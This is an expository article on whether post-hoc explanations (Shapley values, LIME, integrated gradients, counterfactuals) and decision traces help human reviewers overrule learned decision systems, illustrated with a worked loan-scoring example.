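# Explanations and visual decision traces as aids to overruling learned decision systems

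## What a person needs in order to overrule a model

Banks, auditors and public bodies use statistical models to help decide which loans to grant, which payments to stop and which records to inspect. A person can usually reverse such a decision, and the law sometimes requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Many of these models combine so many inputs in such complex ways that nobody can tell by reading the model why it reached a particular decision. Researchers in the field of explainable AI (XAI) have therefore built tools that explain individual decisions to people. How much these tools help people catch and correct a model's mistakes is still disputed.

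### A loan model and its mistakes

A learned decision system is a model fitted to data, together with the rule that turns its output into a decision. For example, an imaginary lender has records of 200,000 past loans. Each record contains the borrower's file from the day of application (income, existing debt, missed payments, time in the current job) and whether the borrower later defaulted. A training procedure searches for a formula that gives high numbers to files like the defaulters' and low numbers to the rest. If the fit is good, the number works as a probability of default, so about one in ten applicants who score 0.1 will default.

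The lender needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Suppose the lender earns £1,500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £6,000 on one that goes bad. At a default probability of p, the average profit per loan is (1 − p) × 1,500 − p × 6,000 pounds, which is positive only when p is below 0.2. So the lender approves applicants who score below 0.2 and refuses everyone else.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because a model puts her risk of default at 0.23. Even if that score is exactly right, 77 out of 100 applicants like her would have repaid, so the fact that she would have repaid does not show that anything malfunctioned. Nobody finds out whether she would have, because she never gets the loan. A person can hope to catch mistakes made earlier in the process. The data may be wrong, for example if one of the two missed payments on her file belongs to a stranger with the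 same name. The model may be poor for people like her, perhaps because few past borrowers had seasonal pay. The threshold may date from a year when losses were higher. Or the score may depend on something the lender has no right to use.

### The steps of an intervention

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes. For a loan officer looking at this refusal, the loop comes down to five steps:

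1. Notice that the case may be wrong.
2. Learn what the decision rested on.
3. Judge whether that basis is sound.
4. Have the authority and the time to change the decision.
5. Act before the effect becomes irreversible.

Gaube and colleagues treat noticing as a problem of signal detection. The overseer collects cues until they add up to a reason to act, so a cue has to exist, and the overseer has to spot it and read it correctly. Credit is a hard case. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), people who review credit scores often have no natural baseline of their own to compare with the model's answer. A radiologist can look at the scan, but a credit officer can't arrive at a score of 0.23 by looking at an applicant. The officer needs some fact about the applicant to start from, such as nine years of current-account history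 without a late payment.

He then has to find out that the missed payments pushed the score over the threshold. Otherwise he may spend the afternoon checking her payslips, which are fine.

Judging a model's decision takes knowledge from outside the system. If the model counted two missed payments, the officer needs the credit bureau's record to check whether the applicant missed them. Recognizing other faults takes knowledge of lending law or of how local employers pay their staff. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a subtler gap in scientific modeling. A model can predict well, and an explanation can describe that model accurately, without anyone having checked whether the model works the way the world works. The same holds in lending. An officer may correctly learn that the model marks people down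 for a short time in their job and still not know whether that makes a nurse on rotating contracts more likely to default.

A person can have formal authority to overrule a model but be unable to use it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require "causal power", meaning that the person can make a relevant difference, and contrast it with "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. The EDPS gives the example of Polish employment offices, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that determined how much support each person got. Advisers had the formal right to change the group, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that right, and some local managers discouraged or forbade its use. Sterz and colleagues also require that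 the person be alert enough to act and want to do so.

A person needs to be able to overrule a model before its decision takes effect. A lender can withdraw a refusal letter, but it cannot bring back a house that the seller has meanwhile sold to someone else. The test in *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before the organisation applies it, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Reviewing a sample of past decisions does not meet the requirement on timing because, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes, the harm may already have happened.

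An explanation mainly helps a person learn what the decision rested on. It may also help them notice a possible error when the stated reason is odd, such as missed payments for a customer who has never missed one, and it can shorten the judging by pointing to the document worth checking. It does not supply the standard of judgement, the authority or the time needed to overrule the model, and reading it takes time. Sterz and colleagues list understandable systems as an aid to what a person knows, which they call "epistemic access", and other features, such as override controls, as aids to causal power. An explanation could still support causal power indirectly. Sterz and colleagues suspect that people who must file a report after each override may hold back when they have no good justification to offer. An explanation that leads the officer to the stranger's missed payment would at least provide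 one.

An explanation of a score covers only the inputs the model had. If the applicant signed a permanent contract yesterday, no explanation of her score will include it, and the officer can discover the omission only by comparing the list of inputs with what he knows about her.

### Kinds of explanation, and ways of responding to them

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's decision that a separate procedure produces after training. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) gives a typical example for a refused loan: the lender would have approved it if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. A procedure can produce such an explanation without examining the model's internals, by feeding the model altered applications and recording which ones it approves.

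A *decision trace* is a record or display of the steps, inside or outside the model, that led from an input to a decision. An external trace of the refusal might show that the system fetched a bureau file at 10:02, matched it to the applicant by name and date of birth, got a score of 0.23 from version 4 of the model, compared it with 0.20 and queued a letter. An internal trace would show the calculation inside the model, such as the branches the application took through a decision tree. The external trace is more useful in this case because the error occurred when the system matched the file to the applicant.

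An *interpretable-by-design model* is simple enough that a person can read it directly, without a separate explanation. The lender could replace its formula with a points card that gives two points for each missed payment and three if debts exceed 40% of income, and refuses anyone with six or more. An applicant with two missed payments and heavy debts gets seven points and is refused. Removing the missed payment that is not hers leaves five, below the threshold for refusal, and the officer can work this out by hand. The EDPS sees a clear advantage in such models for credit scoring because reviewers there have little else to go on. However, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) caution in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone still has to verify.

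The same paper separates two qualities that readers of explanations tend to confuse. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. If a tool attributes the 0.23 to missed payments when the score hardly depends on them and depends mostly on the applicant's debts, the report is unfaithful. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation seems convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. "Short time in current job" will strike most loan officers as a sensible reason for refusal, since they might have given it themselves, even if it had no effect on the score. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was right.

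A person can tell on first reading whether an explanation seems plausible. Faithfulness is harder to assess because nobody can observe a complex model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that each carry their own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In the loan office, an obviously silly reason would make the officer suspicious, but a sensible false one would lead him to check the applicant's employment while the stranger's missed payment stays on her file.

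An *override* is a human decision that replaces the model's output in a particular case, as when the officer approves the loan despite the 0.23. *Overreliance* is accepting the model's output when it is wrong, as when he lets the refusal stand although it is based on someone else's debt. *Automation bias* is the human tendency to follow automated output without checking it enough. For example, an officer may stop opening the bureau files after seeing the model be right all month. Automation bias often produces overreliance, but an officer who checks everything carefully may still miss an error. A high number of overrides is not proof of good oversight, because an officer who overrides freely will reverse some decisions that were right.

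### Who might intervene, and what each can change

The loan officer is only one of several people who might step in, and most of the others never touch an individual application.

| Person | When they act | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Before the decision goes out, or soon after | One application: the data, the amount, the outcome |
| Fraud analyst | Shortly after an alert | One payment or account: release, block, pass upwards |
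| Model validator | Before launch and at intervals afterwards | The whole model: accept it, restrict its use, send it back |
| Auditor | Later, often on a sample of cases | Nothing directly; findings can force changes to cases, controls or the model |
| Affected applicant | After the refusal | Her own data and her own case, by disputing facts and asking for a review |

Even within one case, a person can intervene in several ways. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, orders interventions by the mental effort they take. In lending, the lightest would be to reject the refusal and wait for new information. The officer could also modify the decision and offer a smaller loan. With more effort, he could change the data or the threshold for this one case, for example by deleting the incorrect payment and asking for a new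 score, or try several changes to see how they affect the score. Setting a different rule for a whole class of future applicants, such as those with seasonal pay, would take still more effort. Herrmann counts all of these as temporary. He treats reconfiguring the system, which includes retraining the model, as a separate activity.

The division of labour matters because many faults can be seen at one level but fixed only at another. An officer who sees three wrong bureau matches in a week can correct those three applicants' cases, but he cannot fix the matching process. A validator, who never meets the applicants, could demand that it be fixed. Gaube and colleagues therefore want people who oversee single outputs to be able to report problems to those who oversee the whole system.

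These people also need different things from an explanation. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) consider a yes or no inadequate for a fraud analyst, who should also see the factors behind the flag and the model's confidence in it. A validator needs more detail. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, observe that a bank manager or regulator may want to understand a model's underlying mechanism as well as the main drivers of one decision. The applicant needs something short that she can check against her own life, because she may be the only person who knows that the missed payment is not hers.

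A person can be a required step in a decision process without overseeing it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) gives the example of someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without real judgement.

### The claim that intervention requires explanation

Much of the case for explanation tools rests on the claim that a person can intervene in a learned decision system only if an explanation of its decisions is available. Herrmann calls explainability "indispensable", arguing that people can intervene only if they can identify where an intervention is possible and useful and what effect it will have. He anticipates the objection that a driver can take the wheel without knowing how the parking software works, and rejects it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites the Swiss financial supervisor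 FINMA's similar concern that when nobody can understand, explain or reproduce a model's results, nobody can critically assess them either. Gaube and colleagues write more cautiously that explainability, among other kinds of transparency, may be a prerequisite for effective oversight.

The claim that explanations help an officer overrule a model's wrong refusals combines two questions. The first is whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its decision. If it does not, the officer has learned nothing about the reasons for the refusal, even if he feels better informed. The second is whether officers decide better with the explanation than without it, meaning that they reverse more of the wrong refusals without also reversing more of the right ones.

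Whether an explanation helps its user is a separate question from whether it faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly determined its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the meaningful words more convincing, so they trust the system more when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Conversely, a printout of every multiplication inside the loan model would be perfectly faithful, but an officer with eight minutes per file could do nothing with it.

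## How attribution charts and counterfactual explanations are computed

Feature attribution tools give each input to a loan model a number for its contribution to the score and usually draw the numbers as bars. Counterfactual tools look for a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision and describe it in a sentence. Both work mainly by running the model on altered applications, so their results depend heavily on which alterations they try.

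A model with two inputs is small enough to do all of this by hand. Let d be 1 if an applicant has high debt and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if she has missed payments and 0 if not. The risk score is

s = 2d + m + 2dm

and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 1.5. The last term is an interaction: it adds two points only when both problems are present. There are four possible applicants.

| High debt (d) | Missed payments (m) | Score | Decision |
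|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | Refuse |

The applicant in this example has both debt and missed payments and scores 5. The number of points attributed to the debt depends on the order in which the two problems are added to a clean file. If the debt is added first, it adds 2 points and the missed payments add 3. If the missed payments are added first, they add 1 point and the debt adds 4. The model does not determine which order is correct.

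### Shapley values

The Shapley value settles the matter by averaging over all the orders. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the people who produced it. For an input i out of n inputs, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, so each counts for half. The debt gets (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 and the missed payments get (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, so the bars add up to her whole score of 5.

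In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on the Shapley value formula. They considered all explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, and showed that only Shapley values have three properties together: the numbers sum to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more.

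The number of groups the formula has to score doubles with each added input. A model with 12 inputs has 4,096 groups, and one with 30 has more than a billion. SHAP tools therefore use shortcuts. Some sample a limited number of orders or groups, which works for any model but gives slightly different bars on each run. Others use the structure of a particular kind of model. If the model is a weighted sum and the inputs are independent, the bar for an input is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. Tree SHAP uses the branches of decision trees, and Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network, treating nonlinear steps as linear. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) classifies 24 such algorithms and reports that the specialised ones are much faster.

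### The comparison case behind the bars

Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so computing v(S) requires a value for each input not in S. The calculation above used zeros, which means it compared the applicant with a reference profile of (0,0), somebody with low debt and no missed payments.

The lender also approves people with the profile (0,1), who have low debt but missed payments, and a score of 1. With that profile as the reference, switching the debt to the applicant's value raises the score from 1 to 5 in either order. Switching the missed payments changes nothing, because the applicant has the same value. The debt now gets 4 and the missed payments get 0, so the missed payments no longer appear in the chart, although the model, the applicant and the refusal have not changed.

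Both charts are correct, but they compare her score of 5 with different people's scores. The first uses someone with a clean file, who scores 0, and the second uses someone else with missed payments, who scores 1. An officer who sees only the bars cannot tell which comparison he is looking at. If he is checking whether a stranger's missed payment has ended up on her file, the second chart will lead him to look elsewhere, because the person it compares her with has missed payments too.

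Choosing zeros by default does not avoid the problem, because the meaning of zero depends on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0, an all-zero reference profile gives a man's gender no credit. Recoding men as 1 and adjusting the weights to match produces an equivalent model, but the same man's gender now gets a bar of −10. An average profile fixes this in their example, but it describes a person who is half male and half female. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues for a neutral baseline, because the standard choice of zeros or averages also gives the user no control over the output used for comparison. For a refused loan, more than one reference profile remains possible, as the example shows, even under the seemingly natural requirement that the lender approve the profile.

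Many tools compare the applicant with a whole set of past applicants and average the bars. Suppose the lender has 100 past applicants: 60 with neither problem, 10 with missed payments only, 10 with high debt only and 20 with both. Their average score is 1.3. The averaged bars are 2.2 for debt and 1.5 for missed payments, which add up to 3.7, the gap between 1.3 and the applicant's score of 5. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers the average output as a starting point because a single comparison case can be arbitrary. The tool's user still has to choose the population, and that choice changes the bars. With only the 70 approved applicants as the comparison, the bars become about 3.1 for debt and 1.7 for missed payments.

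The choice of comparison point also changes explanations in real loan data. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) simulated a lender using records of 71,938 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. When they compared refused applicants with the average borrower, loan size had the largest bar in all four cases they examined. One applicant had asked for $16,122 more than average. They then compared each input with the value they would expect for an approved applicant who was otherwise similar. By that comparison, her loan was only $123 larger than expected, but her income was $32,568 lower, and low income became the only stated reason for refusal. This change could lead an officer to check different documents.

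### Inputs that move together

Filling in missing inputs from other people's files creates another difficulty. Suppose the example has a third input, c, which is 1 if the applicant has a credit card at its limit. In the lender's records, everyone with high debt has such a card and nobody else does. The model ignores c, and the applicant has c = 1.

The marginal approach fills in the missing inputs from randomly chosen past applicants, without regard to the inputs it keeps. It gives c a bar of zero, as it should, but to do so it scores applicants who have high debt and no card at its limit, a combination the lender has never seen. This does no harm here, because the model ignores c. If the model used both inputs, the average would include scores for these imaginary applicants that no data supports.

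The conditional approach avoids this by filling in the missing inputs only from past applicants who match the inputs it keeps. All its test cases are then realistic, but c gets undeserved credit. With no inputs known, the expected score is the average, 1.3. Learning only that c = 1 raises it to 4, because everyone with a card at its limit also has high debt. Averaged over all six orders, the bars are about 1.1 for the debt, 1.1 for the card and 1.5 for the missed payments. An officer would conclude that the card mattered as much as the debt, even though changing the card field to 0 would leave the score at 5.

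Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that the conditional approach gave credit to all ten inputs of a diabetes progression model that used only three of them. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden characteristic. They also found the approach fragile when inputs are continuous. If no two people share an exact value, no past case matches the applicant, and every input gets an identical bar, whatever the model does.

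Chen and colleagues are more favourable to the conditional approach, which they think suits someone who wants to know what information a model depends on, such as whether it relies on a protected characteristic through correlated inputs. The marginal approach describes the formula itself. It is more useful to an officer who suspects a wrong entry, since he wants to know what would happen if he changed that field. A third approach fills in missing inputs based on how the inputs cause one another, but Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows the causal structure in the vast majority of applications.

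A tool labeled SHAP may use either the conditional or the marginal approach. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, then proposed approximations that treat the inputs as independent, which amounts to the marginal approach. Tree SHAP exists in both versions. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the uniqueness result of little help in practice because the Shapley value is unique only for a given definition of v(S), and v(S) can be defined in many ways.

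### Local surrogate models

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, takes a different route. It fits a simple formula to the complex model's behaviour near one applicant and shows the coefficients of that simple formula. The method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, has five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by switching randomly chosen inputs off.
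2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a limited number of inputs to the recorded outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count most.
5. Draw the coefficients as bars.

The loan example has only four possible copies. Suppose the original gets a weight of 1, the two copies with one change get 1/2 each, and the clean file gets 1/4. The best-fitting formula is roughly −0.89 + 3.33d + 2.33m, so the bars are 3.3 and 2.3. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that the clean file gets almost no weight, the bars approach 4 and 3. If all four copies get equal weight, the bars are 3 and 2. LIME also has a hidden reference profile, because "off" here means low debt and no missed payments.

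None of these formulas matches the model everywhere, because a linear formula cannot reproduce the interaction. The narrow version is exact for the applicant and for the two people who each differ from her in one respect, but it gives the clean file a score of −2 when the model gives 0. Its bars also add up to 7, two more than her score. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user, which seems the least a tool should do.

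Lundberg and Lee showed that this kind of fitting produces Shapley values under a particular set of weights, a method they call Kernel SHAP. The weights are infinite for the clean file and for the applicant herself, so the formula must match their scores of 0 and 5 exactly, which means the two bars must add up to 5. The remaining copies score 2 (debt only) and 1 (missed payments only). The closest bars that add up to 5 are 3 for debt and 2 for missed payments, each one point above the corresponding score.

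*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the fitted formula, or surrogate, can predict either the model's probabilities or its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability to its complement). Log-odds suit a linear formula better, but they relate less directly to the decision. A bar of 0.4 in log-odds raises a default risk of 50% to about 60%, but a risk of 90% only to about 93%.

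### Gradients and heatmaps

Neural networks allow a quicker method, because software can compute the slope of the output with respect to every input at once. This slope, or gradient, is how fast the score would change if one input moved a little. If d and m in the loan formula could take any value between 0 and 1, the slope for debt would be 2 + 2m and the slope for missed payments would be 1 + 2d. At the applicant's values, these are 4 and 3.

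Slopes at a single point can mislead. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as debt rises from 0 to 1 and then stay flat. For an applicant with a debt of 2, the slope is zero, so a gradient chart would show her debt as contributing nothing, even though it is the only thing that raised her score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem with integrated gradients. The tool walks in a straight line from a reference profile x′ to the actual case x, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that the input travelled:

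IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the reference profile to 1 at the case. In the loan example, starting from (0,0), both inputs equal α all along the path. The slope for debt, 2 + 2α, averages 3, so debt gets 3. The slope for missed payments, 1 + 2α, averages 2, so missed payments get 2. Starting from (0,1), missed payments do not change, so they get zero and debt gets 4. These results match the Shapley values, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the reference profile is (0,0) and the case is (1,3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

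In practice, the tool adds up slopes at a finite number of points, so the total is approximate. With 20 steps, the loan example gives 3.05 and 2.05, which add up to 5.1 instead of 5. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if the error is too large. The method needs a model with usable slopes, which rules out ensembles of decision trees. It also evaluates the model at in-between points that don't match any possible applicant, such as one where the high-debt flag is set to one half.

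The original paper presented integrated gradients as the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims, and it supplies four repaired versions with different assumptions. Even a sound uniqueness proof would not determine which reference profile the user should choose.

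An image has too many pixels for a readable bar chart, so the tool adds up the attributions for each pixel's colour channels and overlays the totals on the picture as a heatmap. Sundararajan and colleagues made such heatmaps for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, colouring pixels green if they raised the output and red if they lowered it. The edges of lesions were green and their interiors red, so the network seemed to rely mainly on the edges. For text, the tool colours the words by their attributions.

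The usual reference image is entirely black. One factor in the formula is the difference between a pixel's value and its reference value, so a black pixel always gets a score of zero. If a bank used a black reference image to explain why a model had flagged a scanned cheque, a signature in pure black ink would be blank on the heatmap even if the model had relied on it.

### Searching for a change that flips the decision

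Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a refusal by a change that would have won approval, such as a higher income. To find such a change, a tool holds the model fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the output that the applicant wants and x is her real application. The first part penalises missing the target and the second penalises straying from the application. The tool raises λ step by step until the result is close enough to the target.

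The distance measure determines what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. A £5,000 change in income then counts as small if incomes vary widely. This measure also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. Without such scaling, the search can produce unrealistic values. In a test on law students' grades, it produced race codes between 0 and 1. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1, one counterfactual contained a grade average of −1.6. Scaling the distances brought the grades back into a normal range, and in a second test the researchers limited every input to the range seen in the data.

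In the version of the search used by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the tool looks for a set of inputs that flips the decision when their values are replaced with reference values. It keeps the set only if no smaller part of it would also flip the decision. In the loan example, replacing the applicant's debt lowers her score from 5 to 1, and she gets the loan. Replacing only the missed payments lowers it to 2, which is not enough to get the loan. Replacing both lowers it to 0, but the tool discards that set because replacing the debt alone is enough. The only remaining explanation is that the lender would have approved her if her debt had not been high.

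Some changes flip a decision but are no use to the person concerned. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a man warned about his risk of a heart attack, who isn't helped by learning that a woman would have got no warning. Their search therefore gives each change a penalty, and an infinite penalty rules a change out. Other tools let the user fix some inputs and limit the range of others. The applicant cannot undo payments she really missed, so a tool that recommends changes should hold m at 1, and it would still find the change to her debt. If she could not reduce her debt either, it would find nothing, and the lender should tell her so.

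An officer looking for mistakes needs different limits on which inputs an explanation may change, because he can delete a stranger's missed payment from the file even though the applicant cannot. If the tool holds m fixed because it is not "actionable", he will never see it in an explanation. Wachter and colleagues list checking the data for errors among the main uses of counterfactuals. They defend treating the inputs as independent partly because one entry can be wrong without another being wrong. The assumption works less well for advice. An applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also shortens her time in her current job, and the model may lower her score for that.

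An input can affect a model's decision even if a counterfactual leaves that input unchanged. In the test on law students, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which exposed the model's bias, but the same model's counterfactuals for white students never changed race.

### Same bars, different ways to get approved

At a threshold of 1.5, the lender refuses everyone with high debt and approves everyone else, so missed payments have no influence on the decision. The chart still shows a bar of 3 for debt and a bar of 2 for missed payments, which a reader could take to mean that debt was 60% responsible for the refusal and missed payments 40%. The bar of 2 correctly measures how much missed payments contributed to the score, but not their effect on the refusal.

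A second model, s = 3d + 2m, has no interaction. The applicant again scores 5, and against (0,0) her bars are again 3 and 2. But removing her debt now leaves a score of 2, and removing her missed payments leaves 3, so she needs to remove both. The bars are the same for both models because the Shapley value splits the two points from the first model's interaction equally, so the debt's 3 is 2 points of its own plus 1 from the interaction. Integrated gradients does the same here, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs. Some tools compute separate numbers for pairs of inputs, but an ordinary chart with one bar per input does not show them.

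Changing the threshold has a similar effect. One possible fix is to compute Shapley values for the decision itself, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The results for the original model follow.

| Lender refuses above | Smallest change that brings approval | Bars for the score (debt, missed payments) | Bars for the decision (debt, missed payments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Remove both | 3, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
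| 1.5 | Remove the debt | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| 2.5 | Remove either one | 3, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The decision bars are correct for the middle row. They are identical in the other two rows, although the applicant has to fix both problems in one case and can fix either one in the other. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same thing with a Lending Club applicant who could change only the loan amount and her income. Either change alone would have been enough for approval. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, she would have needed both, but the bars were 0.5 each in both cases. Two of their refused loans had the same most important inputs, yet one had 6 counterfactual explanations and the other 15, with only one in common. They also constructed a case in which an input with a bar of zero could change the decision on its own.

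Their conclusion that counterfactuals explain decisions better than bars seems right for an officer who wants to know whether correcting an entry would change the outcome. In the original example, he would learn that deleting the missed payments is not enough. But counterfactuals also omit information. "Approve if debt were low" does not show that the missed payments raised this applicant's score from 2 to 5, which matters if the lender also uses the score to set an interest rate or credit limit.

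### Causes in the world and errors in the model

These outputs describe how the system decides, but readers can easily take them for statements about borrowers. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress that a counterfactual identifies what caused the system's decision, which need not be what causes people to default. The same applies to the bars in an attribution chart. Missed payments may raise the risk score because people who lose their jobs tend both to miss payments and to default later. Paying off the arrears with a relative's money would then lower the score without making the borrower any safer. Paterakis and colleagues describe the confusion that results when engineers give managers a ranked list of influential inputs as a rationale. The managers want to know what would happen after a feasible intervention, which the list doesn't show.

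The outputs also do not show whether the model is right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on examples it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. The bars for these words looked like any others, and people recognised the problem because they knew that the words have nothing to do with religion. In lending, a bar for a missed payment looks the same whether the payment was the applicant's or a stranger's. Whether an explanation is faithful to the model is a separate question, and researchers have developed tests for it.

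### Counterfactuals after retraining

A refused applicant may take a year to pay down her debt, and by then the lender will probably have refitted the model to newer data. Suppose the new formula is s = 2d + 1.6m + 1.4dm. She would still score 5 with both problems, and someone with high debt alone would still score 2. But with missed payments alone she now scores 1.6, just above the threshold, so the lender refuses her again even though she has done everything the explanation mentioned.

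The explanation failed because it aimed for the smallest change, which left her close to the threshold. If she had been able to clear both problems, she would have scored 0 under either model. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) proved under simplifying assumptions that smaller changes are on average more likely to fail after an update. They also tested this by training a model on one set of data, generating counterfactuals, training a second model with the same settings on later, corrected or geographically different data, and counting how many counterfactuals the second model rejected. They found failures in data on credit, education and criminal justice. They argue that a lender should be able to honour its advice. An officer with the power to override the model could do that by hand, if someone had kept a record of the advice.

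New data are not even necessary. Many different formulas can fit the same records almost equally well, and a lender may switch from one to another for minor technical reasons. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, search for the smallest change that wins approval from every model in such a group. They define the group as all models whose error is within a small margin ε of the best one, and they approximate it with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of possible coefficients. If a higher score is better for the applicant, her worst score from any model in the ellipsoid is

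θ·x − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x)

where θ holds the best model's coefficients, x is the altered application and H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the coefficients change. The search accepts a change only if this worst score still passes the threshold. The deduction is large where the data do little to pin down the coefficients, so the applicant has to aim further past the threshold there. The guarantee covers only models inside the ellipsoid, and for neural networks the method varies only the last layer. An earlier method, ROAR, from *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), looks for changes that survive shifts in the model caused by changing data.

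Advice can also stop working if enough people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs partly by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A counterfactual tool may tell rejected applicants to be more active there, which they can do without becoming better programmers by using software that posts trivial changes every day. Once many have done this, activity no longer indicates skill, and it stops improving an applicant's chances when the model is refitted. A master's degree would probably keep its value because it makes people better programmers. König and colleagues therefore recommend restricting advice to inputs that cause the outcome. A lender following this recommendation would need to know which entries on a credit file make people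 more likely to repay and which are only correlated with repayment, and it can't learn this from a model fitted to past loans.

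## Displays that trace a decision step by step

Unlike attribution charts and counterfactuals, a decision trace follows one real application through the system. How far an officer can rely on it depends on whether it shows the model's own computation, the computation of a simpler model that imitates the first, or text that a system has produced about its own work.

### Paths through decision trees

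A decision tree is a model made of yes-or-no tests. An application starts at the top, each test sends it down one of two branches, and the leaf where it ends up holds its score. The loan formula s = 2d + m + 2dm, with d for high debt and m for missed payments, fits into a tree with two levels that tests debt first and missed payments second. Its four leaves hold the scores 0, 1, 2 and 5. The path of an applicant with both problems is

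high debt: yes → missed payments: yes → score 5 → above 1.5 → refuse

This trace is exact. It contains every step between her file and the refusal, and an officer can check each one by hand.

The officer can still misread the applicant's path. It includes her missed payments, although they made no difference to the refusal. The order of the tests doesn't show which one mattered either. A tree that tests missed payments first and debt second gives each of the four kinds of applicant the same score as the original tree, but its path begins with the missed payments, which a hurried reader may take for the main reason. To see that the debt alone settles the outcome, the officer needs the whole tree, including the leaves she did not reach. Four leaves are easy to check, but a tree with ten levels can have 1,024, even though each path has at most ten tests.

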